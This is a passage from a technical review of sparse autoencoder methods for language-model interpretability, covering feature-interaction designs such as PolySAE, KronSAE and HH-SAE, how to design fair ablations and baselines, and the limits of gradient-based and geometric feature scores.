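where $p_{12}$ is the joint firing probability. Suppose two features each fire on one token in a thousand and fire together on one in 100,000, ten times as often as chance predicts. If the extra vector has a squared length of 25, missing it costs

$$0.00001 \times 25 = 0.00025$$

In the synthetic benchmark, missing the rarest single feature adds 32 times as much error as missing an interaction between two features. A dictionary could miss about 32,000 such interactions before its error rose by 1% of the average squared length of the benchmark's activations. Tilting the two features' latents towards $v_{12}$ removes at most about 2% of the error from missing their interaction.

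But the squared error rises by the full 25 on tokens where both features fire. An evaluation restricted to those tokens would easily detect an interaction that is too small to notice in the average.

If a flat dictionary learns the combination, the incentive for absorption is stronger than with a parent and child, because one merged latent replaces three active latents instead of two.

We can call $v_{12}$ either an interaction between "star" and "coffee" or the direction of a third feature, "Starbucks", and the activations are identical either way. An interaction term is useful only if it describes many combinations with fewer weights than separate latents would need, or if it matches how the network computes the result. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, so it can't have a latent for each pair.

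### Taking latents apart

One way to study combinations is to decompose latents that have already learned them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one, which had 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small. The second autoencoder represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, it decomposed the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

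To test whether such decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was correct 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of a smaller dictionary trained directly on activations. This suggests that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of more general ones.

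This method handles rare latents unusually well. The second autoencoder's training data contains each latent's direction once, so a latent that fires on one token in a million has the same weight as one that fires on every tenth token. But the method can only decompose latents that the first dictionary has already learned.

It also represents each direction as a sum, so it can't directly identify an interaction. If a latent's direction is $v_1 + v_2 + v_{12}$, with three perpendicular parts of equal length, meta-latents for the first two explain two thirds of its squared length and leave $v_{12}$ unexplained. The meta-latents for GPT-2 Small explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could contain interaction vectors, but it could equally contain details that 2,304 meta-latents were too few to represent.

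### A second sparse layer over the codes

A second layer can instead take the first layer's code as input and have latents that fire on combinations. For two features that are either off or on with strength 1, such a latent could compute

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1.5)$$

$g$ is 0.5 when both features are on and zero otherwise. If $g$ writes along $v_{12}$, it supplies the missing vector. But when strengths vary, a sum doesn't reliably distinguish two moderate features from one strong one. If feature 1 fires alone with strength 2, $g$ is also 0.5.

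The second layer's reconstruction target also affects what it learns. If the target is the first layer's code, the second layer learns which latents tend to fire together, whether or not they interact. If the target is the part of the activation that the first layer failed to reconstruct, a joint latent helps mainly where $v_{12}$ exists, but the gain is again only $p_{12}\lVert v_{12}\rVert^2$. A published model for clinical and fraud data combines two sparse layers with a dense path, so each part needs separate evidence.

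### Product terms in the decoder

Multiplying two latents gives a value that is zero unless both are active. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the ordinary encoder and add products to the decoder. Separate weights for all 134 million pairs would be far too many, so they first compress the code $f$ to a shorter list of numbers, $s = Q^\top f$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length one. The reconstruction is

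$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + C_1 s + \lambda_2\, C_2\, (s_{1:R})^2 + \lambda_3\, C_3\, (s_{1:R})^3$$

The powers apply to each of the first $R$ entries separately, and $R$ is typically 64. Squaring a sum produces the products. If $q_i$ is the list of the first $R$ entries in row $i$ of $Q$, then latents $i$ and $j$ together contribute

$$2\lambda_2\, f_i f_j\; C_2\,(q_i * q_j)$$

where $*$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The cubic term does the same for triples. For GPT-2 Small, all this adds about 3% to the number of weights.

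Koromilas and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time on four language models and tested how well single latents detect labelled concepts. The five-latent figures below add the gains they report to these single-latent scores. All are for TopK:

| Model | Squared error, flat / PolySAE | F1 with one latent, flat / PolySAE | F1 with five latents, flat / PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|
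| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 / 0.55 | 67.1 / 77.9 | 82.3 / 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 0.04 | 71.2 / 77.0 | 81.4 / 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 75.9 / 81.9 | 86.1 / 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 / 1.65 | 67.7 / 68.4 | 84.6 / 77.6 |

Across all twelve combinations of model and sparsity method, PolySAE's average gain is 8 points with one latent and about 5.5 with five. On Gemma-2-2B, the average gain falls from 3.3 points to 0.3. Koromilas and colleagues' interpretation is that PolySAE benefits less from extra latents because it concentrates each concept in fewer of them. That interpretation fits the GPT-2 results, but on Gemma with TopK, the smaller benefit leaves PolySAE seven points below the baseline.

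It is also unclear whether interactions cause the gains. Probing uses the latents themselves, so it doesn't test the product terms directly. In the main ablation, limiting the rank lowered F1 on GPT-2 from 76.0 to 75.0, and making the columns of $Q$ perpendicular raised it to 77.9. All three versions had product terms, so the ablation doesn't show what these terms contribute.

One alternative explanation is that the product terms act as a dense path. The 64 squared values are non-zero on almost every input and don't count towards L0. Deng and colleagues found that a linear path of rank 24 also improved probing. A flat dictionary with a dense path of rank 64 would therefore be a more informative baseline than a flat dictionary alone.

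Koromilas and colleagues offer three further pieces of evidence for interactions. First, the strength of the learned interaction between two latents is almost unrelated to how often they fire together (correlation 0.06). The interaction terms therefore probably don't just record co-occurrence, but random interaction weights would also give a correlation near zero.

Second, GPT-4o-mini rated how well each of 70,000 interactions matched the combined meaning of its two latents, and 8,550 of them (12%) scored above 0.9 out of 1. For example, "star" and "coffee" interacted in a passage about Starbucks. Rating randomly paired latents the same way would show how many of these matches to expect by chance.

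Third, they steered GPT-2 by adding the directions of two latents to its activations. With the latents for Canada and oil, GPT-2 produced the name of the Keystone pipeline. In 21 of 27 combinations, PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank more than a flat dictionary's did. But they added only the linear directions $d_i + d_j$, without the product term. The result suggests that PolySAE learned better directions for single features, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the interaction vectors affect the model.

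Rare pairs are also harder to capture because all pairs share the 64 output directions in $C_2$, and common interactions will largely determine which directions the decoder learns. A rare pair benefits if its extra vector resembles those of common pairs. An unusual extra vector will remain mostly in the error, since a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has only about 8% of its squared length in a 64-dimensional subspace.

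### AND gates in the encoder

KronSAE puts the products in the encoder and leaves the decoder linear. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the latents into groups called heads. Each head has $m$ "base" readings $u_i$ and $n$ "extension" readings $w_j$ of the activation, and it produces one latent for each of their $mn$ combinations:

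$$f_{ij} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{u_i\, w_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } w_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TopK then selects the strongest latents as usual. Unlike the thresholded sum above, this gate stays at zero if only one reading is positive, no matter how strong it is.

With $m = n = 4$, a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs 1,024 heads and 8,192 encoder patterns, half the usual number. Kurochkin and colleagues could cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than one percentage point of explained variance. At an L0 of 32, KronSAE with TopK explained 81.4% of the variance, compared with 80.9% for plain TopK. Combining the gates with JumpReLU reduced explained variance from 81.3% to 79.0%. On Gemma-2-2B, KronSAE also tended to have less absorption than TopK.

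The readings that a gate combines are often not recognisable features. One base reading responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual ideas. Three of its four extensions each selected one of these meanings. The fourth produced a latent for steroids and hormones, which is hard to explain as an overlap between the two readings. The gate seems mostly to extract one clear meaning from an ambiguous reading, so its output needn't be an interaction between two features.

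The shared encoder may still help rare combinations. Each base reading is trained on all the inputs where any of its four latents fires, so a rare latent can use a pattern learned from more common ones. The rare latent's decoder direction doesn't benefit in this way, because it is trained only on that latent's own inputs. KronSAE also has only 16 combinations per head, and each takes up a dictionary entry, so the calculation for $v_{12}$ applies to it as it does to a flat dictionary.

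### Instability when features add up

Designs that combine features need the code to be accurate when many features are active. In *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, Zhou (2026) studied the effect of adding many feature directions together. The sum overlaps slightly with the directions of unrelated latents, which also fire if the overlap is large enough. ReLU makes this worse because it removes negative overlaps and keeps positive ones, so the errors no longer cancel on average.

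We can estimate the size of the effect using 40 random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The overlap between their sum and an unrelated latent has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40/4096} \approx 0.10$. ReLU raises the mean to 0.04. If the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.15 with one another, which is about what Zhou found for related features, their sum is longer and the standard deviation before ReLU rises to 0.26.

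Zhou tested this on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that processes images and text, with a dictionary of 32,768 latents. The features came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, and represented attributes such as "red" and "cylinder". As Zhou added more features, spurious activity stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The rise came earlier than the theory for random directions predicted. Zhou attributes this to correlations between real features.

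The general trend is more credible than the exact threshold. Zhou's formula requires a certain sum to equal 1, but in this experiment, where the dictionary is eight times as wide as the activation, the sum is about 6 for any number of features up to the number of dimensions. Zhou also tested sums of steering vectors, not trained interaction terms.

Errors in the code matter for interaction terms because one false latent affects many pairs. With 64 active latents there are 2,016 pairs. If five latents are false, about 300 pairs, or 15%, include at least one of them. Multiplying two latents' values shrinks the error when both are small, since $0.04 \times 0.04$ is 0.0016. The geometric mean in KronSAE doesn't have this effect, because the mean of 0.04 and 0.04 is still 0.04. Anyone who wants to detect combinations should therefore first measure how often each latent fires falsely.

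### Choosing an addition and testing it

The right addition depends on how the flat dictionary fails. If general latents miss specific cases, Matryoshka has the best evidence and is simple to implement. If known parents lack latents for their rare children, small dictionaries under those parents are worth trying. If the children have latents but stronger features hide them, Matching Pursuit is worth trying. Neither small dictionaries nor Matching Pursuit has yet shown an advantage for rare children on language models.

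Before adding interaction terms, a builder can check whether an interaction exists. For two labelled features, the average activations under the four possible conditions give an estimate:

$$v_{12} \approx \bar{x}_{\text{both}} - \bar{x}_{\text{only 1}} - \bar{x}_{\text{only 2}} + \bar{x}_{\text{neither}}$$

In the earlier example, 50 million tokens would include about 500 with both features. If activations vary as much as in the synthetic benchmark, sampling noise adds about $809/500 = 1.6$ to the squared length of the estimate, far below the true value of 25. An interaction that hardly affects the training loss can therefore be easy to measure. But texts that contain both features may differ from other texts in many ways, and the estimate includes those differences. Matched passages that differ only in the two features would give a cleaner estimate.

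If only a few known pairs matter, adding one latent for each estimated $v_{12}$ is simpler than training a general interaction decoder. When the pairs are unknown, product terms and second layers are worth trying, but there is no evidence yet that they find rare interactions in language models.

Any addition should beat a flat dictionary with the same number of weights and the same L0. The flat baseline may need a different width from the structured model:

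| Addition | Structured model | Flat dictionary with as many weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionaries (Muchane and colleagues) | 16,000 top-level latents, 16 sublatents each | About 80,000 latents |
| Product terms (PolySAE on GPT-2 Small) | 16,384 latents | About 16,830 latents |
| AND gates (KronSAE, $m = n = 4$) | 16,384 latents | About 12,290 latents |

L0 has to count every active sublatent and second-layer latent, so the baseline for the first design in the table is a flat dictionary with 64 active latents instead of 32. If a design has values that are active on every input, such as PolySAE's squared channels, its baseline needs an equally wide dense path.

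The comparison should also use the inputs where the addition is supposed to help. For a hierarchy, these are inputs with a rare child feature, and the builder should measure recall for both the child and its parent. For an interaction term, they are inputs where both features fire and inputs where only one does, because a term that also fires for a single feature has not learned the combination.

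## Designing ablations that show what each component contributes

A fair baseline shows whether a structured autoencoder beats a flat one. Researchers use ablations to find out which components are responsible for any improvement, but "ablation" can refer to three different experiments. A component can matter a great deal in one and hardly at all in another.

| Experiment | What the builder does | What the result shows |
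|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new autoencoder without the component | Whether training needs the component to reach the same quality |
| Switching off | Disables a path in a finished autoencoder | Whether the finished autoencoder relies on the path |
| Removal in the host network | Deletes latents from a language model's activations and runs its remaining layers | Whether the model uses what the latents encode |

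### How to run each experiment

A retraining ablation means training a second autoencoder on the same data, with the component left out from the start. The learning rate and sparsity setting need retuning because the old values suited the full design. The versions of BeFOND with ordinary gradients were ablations of this kind. Other parts can compensate for the missing component during training, so a small drop in quality means that the component is replaceable, though it may still do a lot in the full design.

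Switching off the dense path means replacing its output with a constant while keeping all the trained weights. If the dictionary reads the residual $\tilde{x} - UV\tilde{x}$, there are two ways to do this. Replacing the output only in the final reconstruction leaves the sparse code unchanged. Replacing it in the encoder's input as well exposes the encoder to background activity that was absent in training, so many latents will misfire. A report should state which version was used.

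The first version can be uninformative about reconstruction. Suppose a detached path projects onto a subspace and the dictionary writes only outside that subspace. Switching off the path then raises the squared error by exactly the variance inside the subspace, which can be calculated without running the ablation.

Removal in the host network starts by writing the activation as a reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. The builder holds $e$ fixed and changes latent $j$ from its value $f_j$ to a replacement $r_j$:

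$$x' = x - (f_j - r_j)\,d_j$$

The model's remaining layers then run on $x'$. Without an edit, the model's output stays the same, so any change comes from the edit and not from poor reconstruction.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied this procedure to every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their autoencoders left 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and all of this error stayed in the model. If part of a feature is in the error, or in a dense path that the builder also holds fixed, that part still reaches later layers after the feature's latent is removed. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

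### What to put in place of the removed value

Ablating a component means replacing its value with another, because a network has no blank value. The simplest choice is zero, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is arbitrary and can push a model far outside its usual range. Mean replacement uses the component's average over a set of reference inputs, and resampling uses its value on another input. Both delete only information that varies across the reference inputs. If all the reference texts are in English, a direction that represents the language of the text keeps its value, so the ablation can't show that the model needs it.

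Averages can also leak information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 samples. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean at that position is that prompt's own value.

The choice has very different consequences for dense and rare activity. Take a background signal with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a latent that fires with strength 5 on one input in a thousand. The average squared change to the activation is:

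| | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background signal | 104 | 4 | 8 |
| Rare latent | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Replacing the background with zero makes a change 26 times as large as replacing it with its mean, mostly because using zero removes the constant mean. If the dense path receives activations with the mean already subtracted, its average output is zero and the two replacements are the same. For the rare latent, they are nearly identical anyway because its mean is only 0.005.

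Resampling a rare latent usually sets it to zero on inputs where it fires, but also gives it a positive value on a few inputs where it was silent. Each case affects $p(1-p)$ of all inputs, where $p$ is the firing probability, so half of the edits insert the feature where it doesn't belong.

A builder can avoid this by leaving zeros in place and replacing positive values only with other positive values. That tests whether the latent's strength matters, so a feature that always fires at the same strength would show no effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares both rules on GPT-2. Its measure of sharing among the 50 top-ranked latents was 4% when zeros were included and 83% when they stayed in place. For an autoencoder with a bypass, the figures were 77.5% and 85%.

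The choice of replacement value also matters more when an ablation keeps one component and replaces everything else than when it replaces only that component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports both tests for circuits, the sets of model parts that produce a given prediction. Replacing the circuit with zeros broke the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. Keeping only the circuit preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was replaced with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

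Setting a rare latent to zero on the inputs where it fires is the clearest test of the effect of its presence. A large effect from zeroing a dense path may only show that later layers received unfamiliar activations, so it is safer to report results for both mean and resampled replacement.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a design has a dense path and a second sparse layer, and a builder trains all four combinations. The score is recall on rare features, in percent. The numbers below are invented and show three ways the results could turn out:

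| | Redundant parts | Independent parts | Dependent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Dense path only | 60 | 52 | 42 |
| Second layer only | 58 | 50 | 40 |
| Both parts | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Loss from removing the dense path | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| Loss from removing the second layer | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Main effect of the dense path | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Main effect of the second layer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
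| Interaction | −16 | 0 | 20 |

A part's main effect is the average benefit of adding it, with and without the other part. If $y_{ds}$ is the score, with $d = 1$ when the dense path is present and $s = 1$ when the second layer is, then

$$\text{main effect of the dense path} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{10} - y_{00}) + (y_{11} - y_{01})\big]$$

$$\text{interaction} = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

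For redundant parts, the main effect of the dense path is $(20 + 4)/2 = 12$ and the interaction is $62 - 60 - 58 + 40 = -16$. The interaction formula has the same form as the estimate of $v_{12}$ for two features, but is applied here to parts of the autoencoder.

Most published ablations remove one part at a time from the full design, which gives only the two loss rows. With redundant parts, the losses of 4 and 2 make it look as if each part contributes little, yet removing both loses 22 points. With dependent parts, the losses add up to 42, nearly twice the total benefit, and a reader might credit the second layer with 20 points even though it adds nothing without the dense path. The main effects are the same in all three columns, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart either. Calculating the interaction requires the cell with neither part.

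The four cells have to come from the same kind of experiment. If the builder retrains without the dense path but only switches off the second layer after training, the two losses will differ partly because the methods differ.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a main effect. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, five seeds per cell give a standard error of 1.3 points for a main effect, 1.9 for a single removal and 2.7 for the interaction. That is precise enough to reliably detect an interaction of −16, but not one of 4. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 2 would take nine seeds per cell, or 36 training runs.

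The size of an interaction depends on the scale too. Suppose each part halves the error whether or not the other is present, so that the four cells are 40, 20, 20 and 10. The formula gives an interaction of 10, but on a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero. A builder should choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Controls

The versions with and without a component should have the same number of weights and the same L0. A dense path of rank $r$ has as many weights as $r$ ordinary latents, which is negligible in a large dictionary, but its $r$ values are active on every input. If a model has a path of rank 24 beside a dictionary with an L0 of 40, the builder should compare it with two flat dictionaries, one with an L0 of 40 and one with an L0 of 64, which includes the path's 24 values.

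When the ablation deletes a subspace from the host network, the builder should also delete other subspaces of the same rank for comparison. A random 24-dimensional subspace of a 2,304-dimensional space contains about 1% of the variance on average, so deleting it tests only whether losing any 24 dimensions is harmful. The top 24 principal components contain more variance than any other subspace of that rank. If removing the path does more damage than removing these components, the amount of variance removed can't explain the difference. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, removing the path raised the loss 7.5-fold, while removing the components raised it 2.8-fold.

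For sets of latents or other model parts, the equivalent is a random set of matching size. Li and Subramani studied five language models on six tasks, such as addition and science questions. They ranked the parts of each model by their estimated effect on each of 1,000 examples, then built a circuit from those in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. For each circuit $S$, they drew a control set $S_C$ from the parts outside it, with the same number of parts of each type, and calculated

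$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } S_C - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Matching a random control to the circuit's component types matters because a whole MLP block (a layer's feedforward network) does far more than one attention head. In one model, MLP blocks were about 4% of all components but up to 41% of a circuit, so an unmatched random control would have consisted almost entirely of heads.

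Control latents also have to be active. Only 3 to 7% of the 425,984 latents for Gemma-2-2B had any score on a given example, so Li and Subramani drew their control from latents that had a score on at least one training example. Rare latents need a stricter match, because a control latent that doesn't fire on the tested inputs can't affect the results. The control latents should fire on the same inputs as the rare latents, with similar strength.

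Removing circuits made of heads and MLP blocks often did more damage than removing the control. But removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own, so these circuits were important to the models in general. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points under one ranking method and 5.4 under another. For circuits made of single neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Anyone who claims that a latent represents a particular concept should therefore also test whether removing it affects unrelated concepts.

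The main findings held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

Both sides of a comparison also need the same metric. Comparing a path's effect on explained variance with a second layer's effect on next-token loss would not show which contributes more. The metric must also be able to change when a component is removed. Gemma-2-2B got 51% of true-or-false logic questions right, about what guessing would achieve, so removing a circuit could barely lower its accuracy.

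### Removing connections step by step

An ablation can also remove connections between latents instead of the latents themselves. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that does this for two autoencoders at different depths of a network. It estimates how strongly each latent in the earlier autoencoder affects each latent in the later one, then keeps only the strongest $n$ connections. For each $n$, it measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change, using the KL divergence between the original and altered models' outputs. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against $n$, so a low score means that a few connections are enough to keep the outputs close to the original.

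Fillingham and colleagues used this score, where lower is better, to compare ordinary TopK autoencoders with Staircase autoencoders, which reuse the latents of earlier layers and add new ones at each layer. Across the transformer blocks of a very small language model, the Staircase design's total area was 29% larger, but its score was 63% lower after they divided each area by the number of possible connections.

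The reversal comes from dividing by the number of possible connections. Around the last block, the Staircase dictionaries are four and five times as wide as the ordinary ones, so they have 20 times as many possible connections. Their area was 2.26 times as large, and $2.26/20 = 0.11$, which was reported as an 89% improvement. Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive latents can improve the relative score, while the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. On GPT-2 Small, the Staircase design improved the relative score by 38.7%. With dictionaries of equal width, there would be no need to choose between the two scores.

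This method is poorly suited to rare interactions because it ranks connections by the root mean square of their effect. A connection with effect $c$ on a share $p$ of samples scores $c\sqrt{p}$. If it is active on one sample in 10,000, its score is $c/100$, and a constantly active connection with one fiftieth of the effect would outrank it. The rare connection would be among the first removed, and removing it would barely change an average over ordinary prompts.

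### How rarity affects the estimate

Averaging over all inputs hides the effect of removing a rare latent, just as it hides rare features in the reconstruction error. If the latent fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs and removing it changes the model's loss by $\delta$ on those inputs, the average change over all inputs is only $p\,\delta$. The experiment should therefore measure the effect on inputs where the latent fires and report $p$ separately.

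The number of firing inputs it needs depends on how much the effect varies. For a 95% confidence interval that extends half the effect's size in each direction, the number is about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the effect between firing inputs. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, that is 64 inputs. If the latent fires once in a million tokens, finding them takes about 64 million tokens of ordinary text, but the altered model has to run only on the passages that contain them, because setting a silent latent to zero changes nothing.

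Retraining doesn't have this advantage, because two separately trained autoencoders differ on every input. Suppose the difference in loss between them varies from token to token with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Detecting the same rare effect in the overall average would take

$$\frac{16 \times 0.1^2}{(10^{-6} \times 0.5)^2} = 6.4 \times 10^{11}$$

or 640 billion tokens. Even that would not remove the random variation between training runs. On inputs that contain the feature, a few dozen examples per run could be enough.

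Comparing recall takes more examples. If two designs each detect about half of a feature's occurrences and make independent errors, measuring the difference in their recall with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 800 occurrences. On the synthetic benchmark, collecting that many takes 1.6 million inputs for the rarest feature and about 1.8 billion for a typical positively correlated pair of such features.

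The firing inputs should come from known features or human labels, not from the latents under test. Inputs selected by a latent's own firing leave out every case it missed, and they would differ between two retrained dictionaries. If the builder picks latents because removing them had a large effect, the final estimate should use new inputs, since the largest effects in any sample are partly due to chance.

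Requiring a latent to recur across examples can also hide rare features. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, Gemma-2-2B had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. Removing the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own highest-ranked latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

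### What feature scores identify

Researchers often choose to remove latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do. In one of its examples, two coordinates of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More data of the same kind can't reveal this, because the two coordinates never differ.

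The model's gradients supply the missing information. Let $z$ be a latent's strength on an input and $\Gamma$ the rate at which the output changes along the latent's direction. Setting the latent to zero then changes the output by about $-z\,\Gamma$, and the average change is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[z\,\Gamma] = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]}_{\text{product of means}}\ \underbrace{-\,\mathrm{cov}(z, \Gamma)}_{\text{covariance term}}$$

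Guo and colleagues show that, ignoring signs, the covariance term exceeds the product of means when the correlation between $z$ and $\Gamma$, multiplied by both coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean), is above 1. A latent that is either off or on at a fixed strength has a coefficient of variation of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which it fires. This is 1 for a latent that fires on half of all inputs and about 32 for one that fires on one in a thousand.

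Suppose the rarer of these latents fires with strength 5, and the output's sensitivity $\Gamma$ is 0.2 on inputs where it fires and 0.01 elsewhere. Removing the latent changes the output by −1 when it fires, which averages to −0.001 over all inputs because it fires on one input in 1,000. The mean change in the latent is −0.005, and the mean sensitivity is about 0.01 because nearly all inputs lack the feature. The product of these means, $-0.005 \times 0.01 = -0.00005$, is about 5% of the average effect, and the covariance term accounts for the other 95%.

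The problem arises when a model is sensitive to a direction mainly in the contexts where the feature occurs, which seems likely for many specialised features. If the feature is rare, the average gradient then mostly reflects inputs where it is absent. Rarity alone doesn't cause the problem, because if the model were equally sensitive on all inputs, the covariance would be zero at any firing probability.

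Guo and colleagues measured the covariance term and the product of means on ten tasks, such as recalling capital cities. The covariance term was larger in 52% of cases for GPT-2, 34% for Gemma-2-2B, 39% for Gemma-2-9B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. Including it reversed the sign of the estimate in 4 to 26% of cases. In a separate analysis limited to latents that fired at the last position on at least 10% of prompts, the covariance term was larger in only 3 to 4% of cases for the Gemma models. This fits the rarity explanation, but that analysis also ranked latents by a different score.

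They then removed single latents and compared the results with two predictions. When removal changed the output, the gradient on each prompt correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear regression of the output on the activation's component along the latent's direction was right in 17 to 35%. Much of the regression's error came from using only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for latents that fired earlier, and those predictions counted as wrong. But regressions that averaged over the prompt's tokens also often predicted the wrong sign.

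A gradient scores every latent with one backward pass per prompt, so it is a quick way to choose candidates for real ablations. For rare latents, the builder should multiply strength by sensitivity on each firing input before averaging. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum strength, the gradient approximation was off by more than half for most of the latents they tested.

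### Matching directions and latents that never fire

Geometric scores have a similar weakness, because they compare directions without checking whether a latent fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a tiny network that compresses 32 features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the most similar of 128 dictionary latents, presented the feature alone and recorded whether the latent fired. Bal also set the latent to zero and, separately, forced it on when the feature was absent. In both cases, Bal compared the effect on that feature's output with the average effect on the others.

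In one set of runs, a deliberately poor TopK autoencoder with 13 active latents had 18 features with a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.90), and the matched latent never fired for 3 of them. In a good autoencoder with four active latents, this happened for 2 of 22. The paper's abstract misleadingly reports that it happened for up to 77% of features with a close match. That figure comes from another set of runs, in which 17 of all 22 matched latents in the poor autoencoder never fired, and the text identifies only one of those 17 as a close match.

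The poor setting gave close matches for about 11% of the features in earlier runs and for 18 of 22 in the later run. Bal notes that the later training procedure converged to different weights, but a shift this large is still a strong reason to run several seeds.

All five silent matches in the second set involve features that point in opposite directions along one line. Bal ignored the sign of the similarity, so one latent could match both features, although it can fire for only one. These cases show that a score that ignores sign, as MCC does, can count a latent as a near-perfect match for a feature it never detects. The dictionary may still contain the feature, because another latent may point the right way with a slightly lower similarity.

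Forcing these latents to a negative value still changed the right feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs. An encoder with a ReLU can't produce negative values, so the latents worked for steering but not for monitoring. A safety team needs to test a latent on the task it will be used for.

Bal also checked 83 hand-written concepts on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the concept's estimated direction, and for one of the seven, the latent never fired on the concept's eight positive prompts. This is weak evidence that the latent doesn't respond to the concept, because a latent that fires on 31% of a concept's occurrences would still miss all eight prompts about 5% of the time.

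## Checking a published ablation of a dense path and two sparse layers

The Hybrid Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder (HH-SAE) has a dense path, a sparse layer for single features and a second sparse layer for combinations of features. Wu and colleagues published it in May 2026, along with an ablation of the dense path. They report a "13.46% utility collapse" after removing the path. They conclude that sparse layers can't find rare combinations without it, but their table supports only part of that conclusion.

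The paper starts from "feature density conflict", its term for the crowding described earlier, in which background activity takes up the few latents that a sparse layer can use at a time. If this is right, a sparse layer trained beside a dense path should detect rare events better than the same layer trained without one.

### The design, the loss and the data

The dense path is 32 values wide and represents the background ("context"). (Wu and colleagues label it $L_0$, which here doesn't mean the number of active latents.) The sparse layers represent what is left after subtracting the background. Each first-layer latent represents a single feature, and each second-layer latent draws on several first-layer latents. For example, one second-layer latent for card fraud combines four first-layer latents that represent frequent transactions, unusual distances, mismatched addresses and a pattern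 over time.

Other second-layer latents are much broader. Wu and colleagues sorted those for hospital patients into five groups. The average number of first-layer latents that each second-layer latent draws on ranges from 86 to 169 across the groups. They use the groups' entropy, which is between 4.2 and 4.9, as a measure of synergy. But high entropy is no evidence that the features interact, because entropy measures how evenly a total is spread. An equal mixture of 100 unrelated latents has an entropy of $\ln 100 = 4.6$, while a precise combination of two has at most $\ln 2 = 0.7$.

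The reconstruction loss uses the labels that the model is later tested on. In general form, a loss of this kind is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} w(y_n)\, \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert_2^2$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for a rare event and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets how much each kind of case counts. If 3.5% of cases are fraudulent and each counts ten times as much as a normal one, fraud makes up 27% of the total weight. This is a sensible way to use labels, but it makes HH-SAE partly supervised. Its latents are not what an ordinary autoencoder would find in the same data, and a fair competitor should have the same labels.

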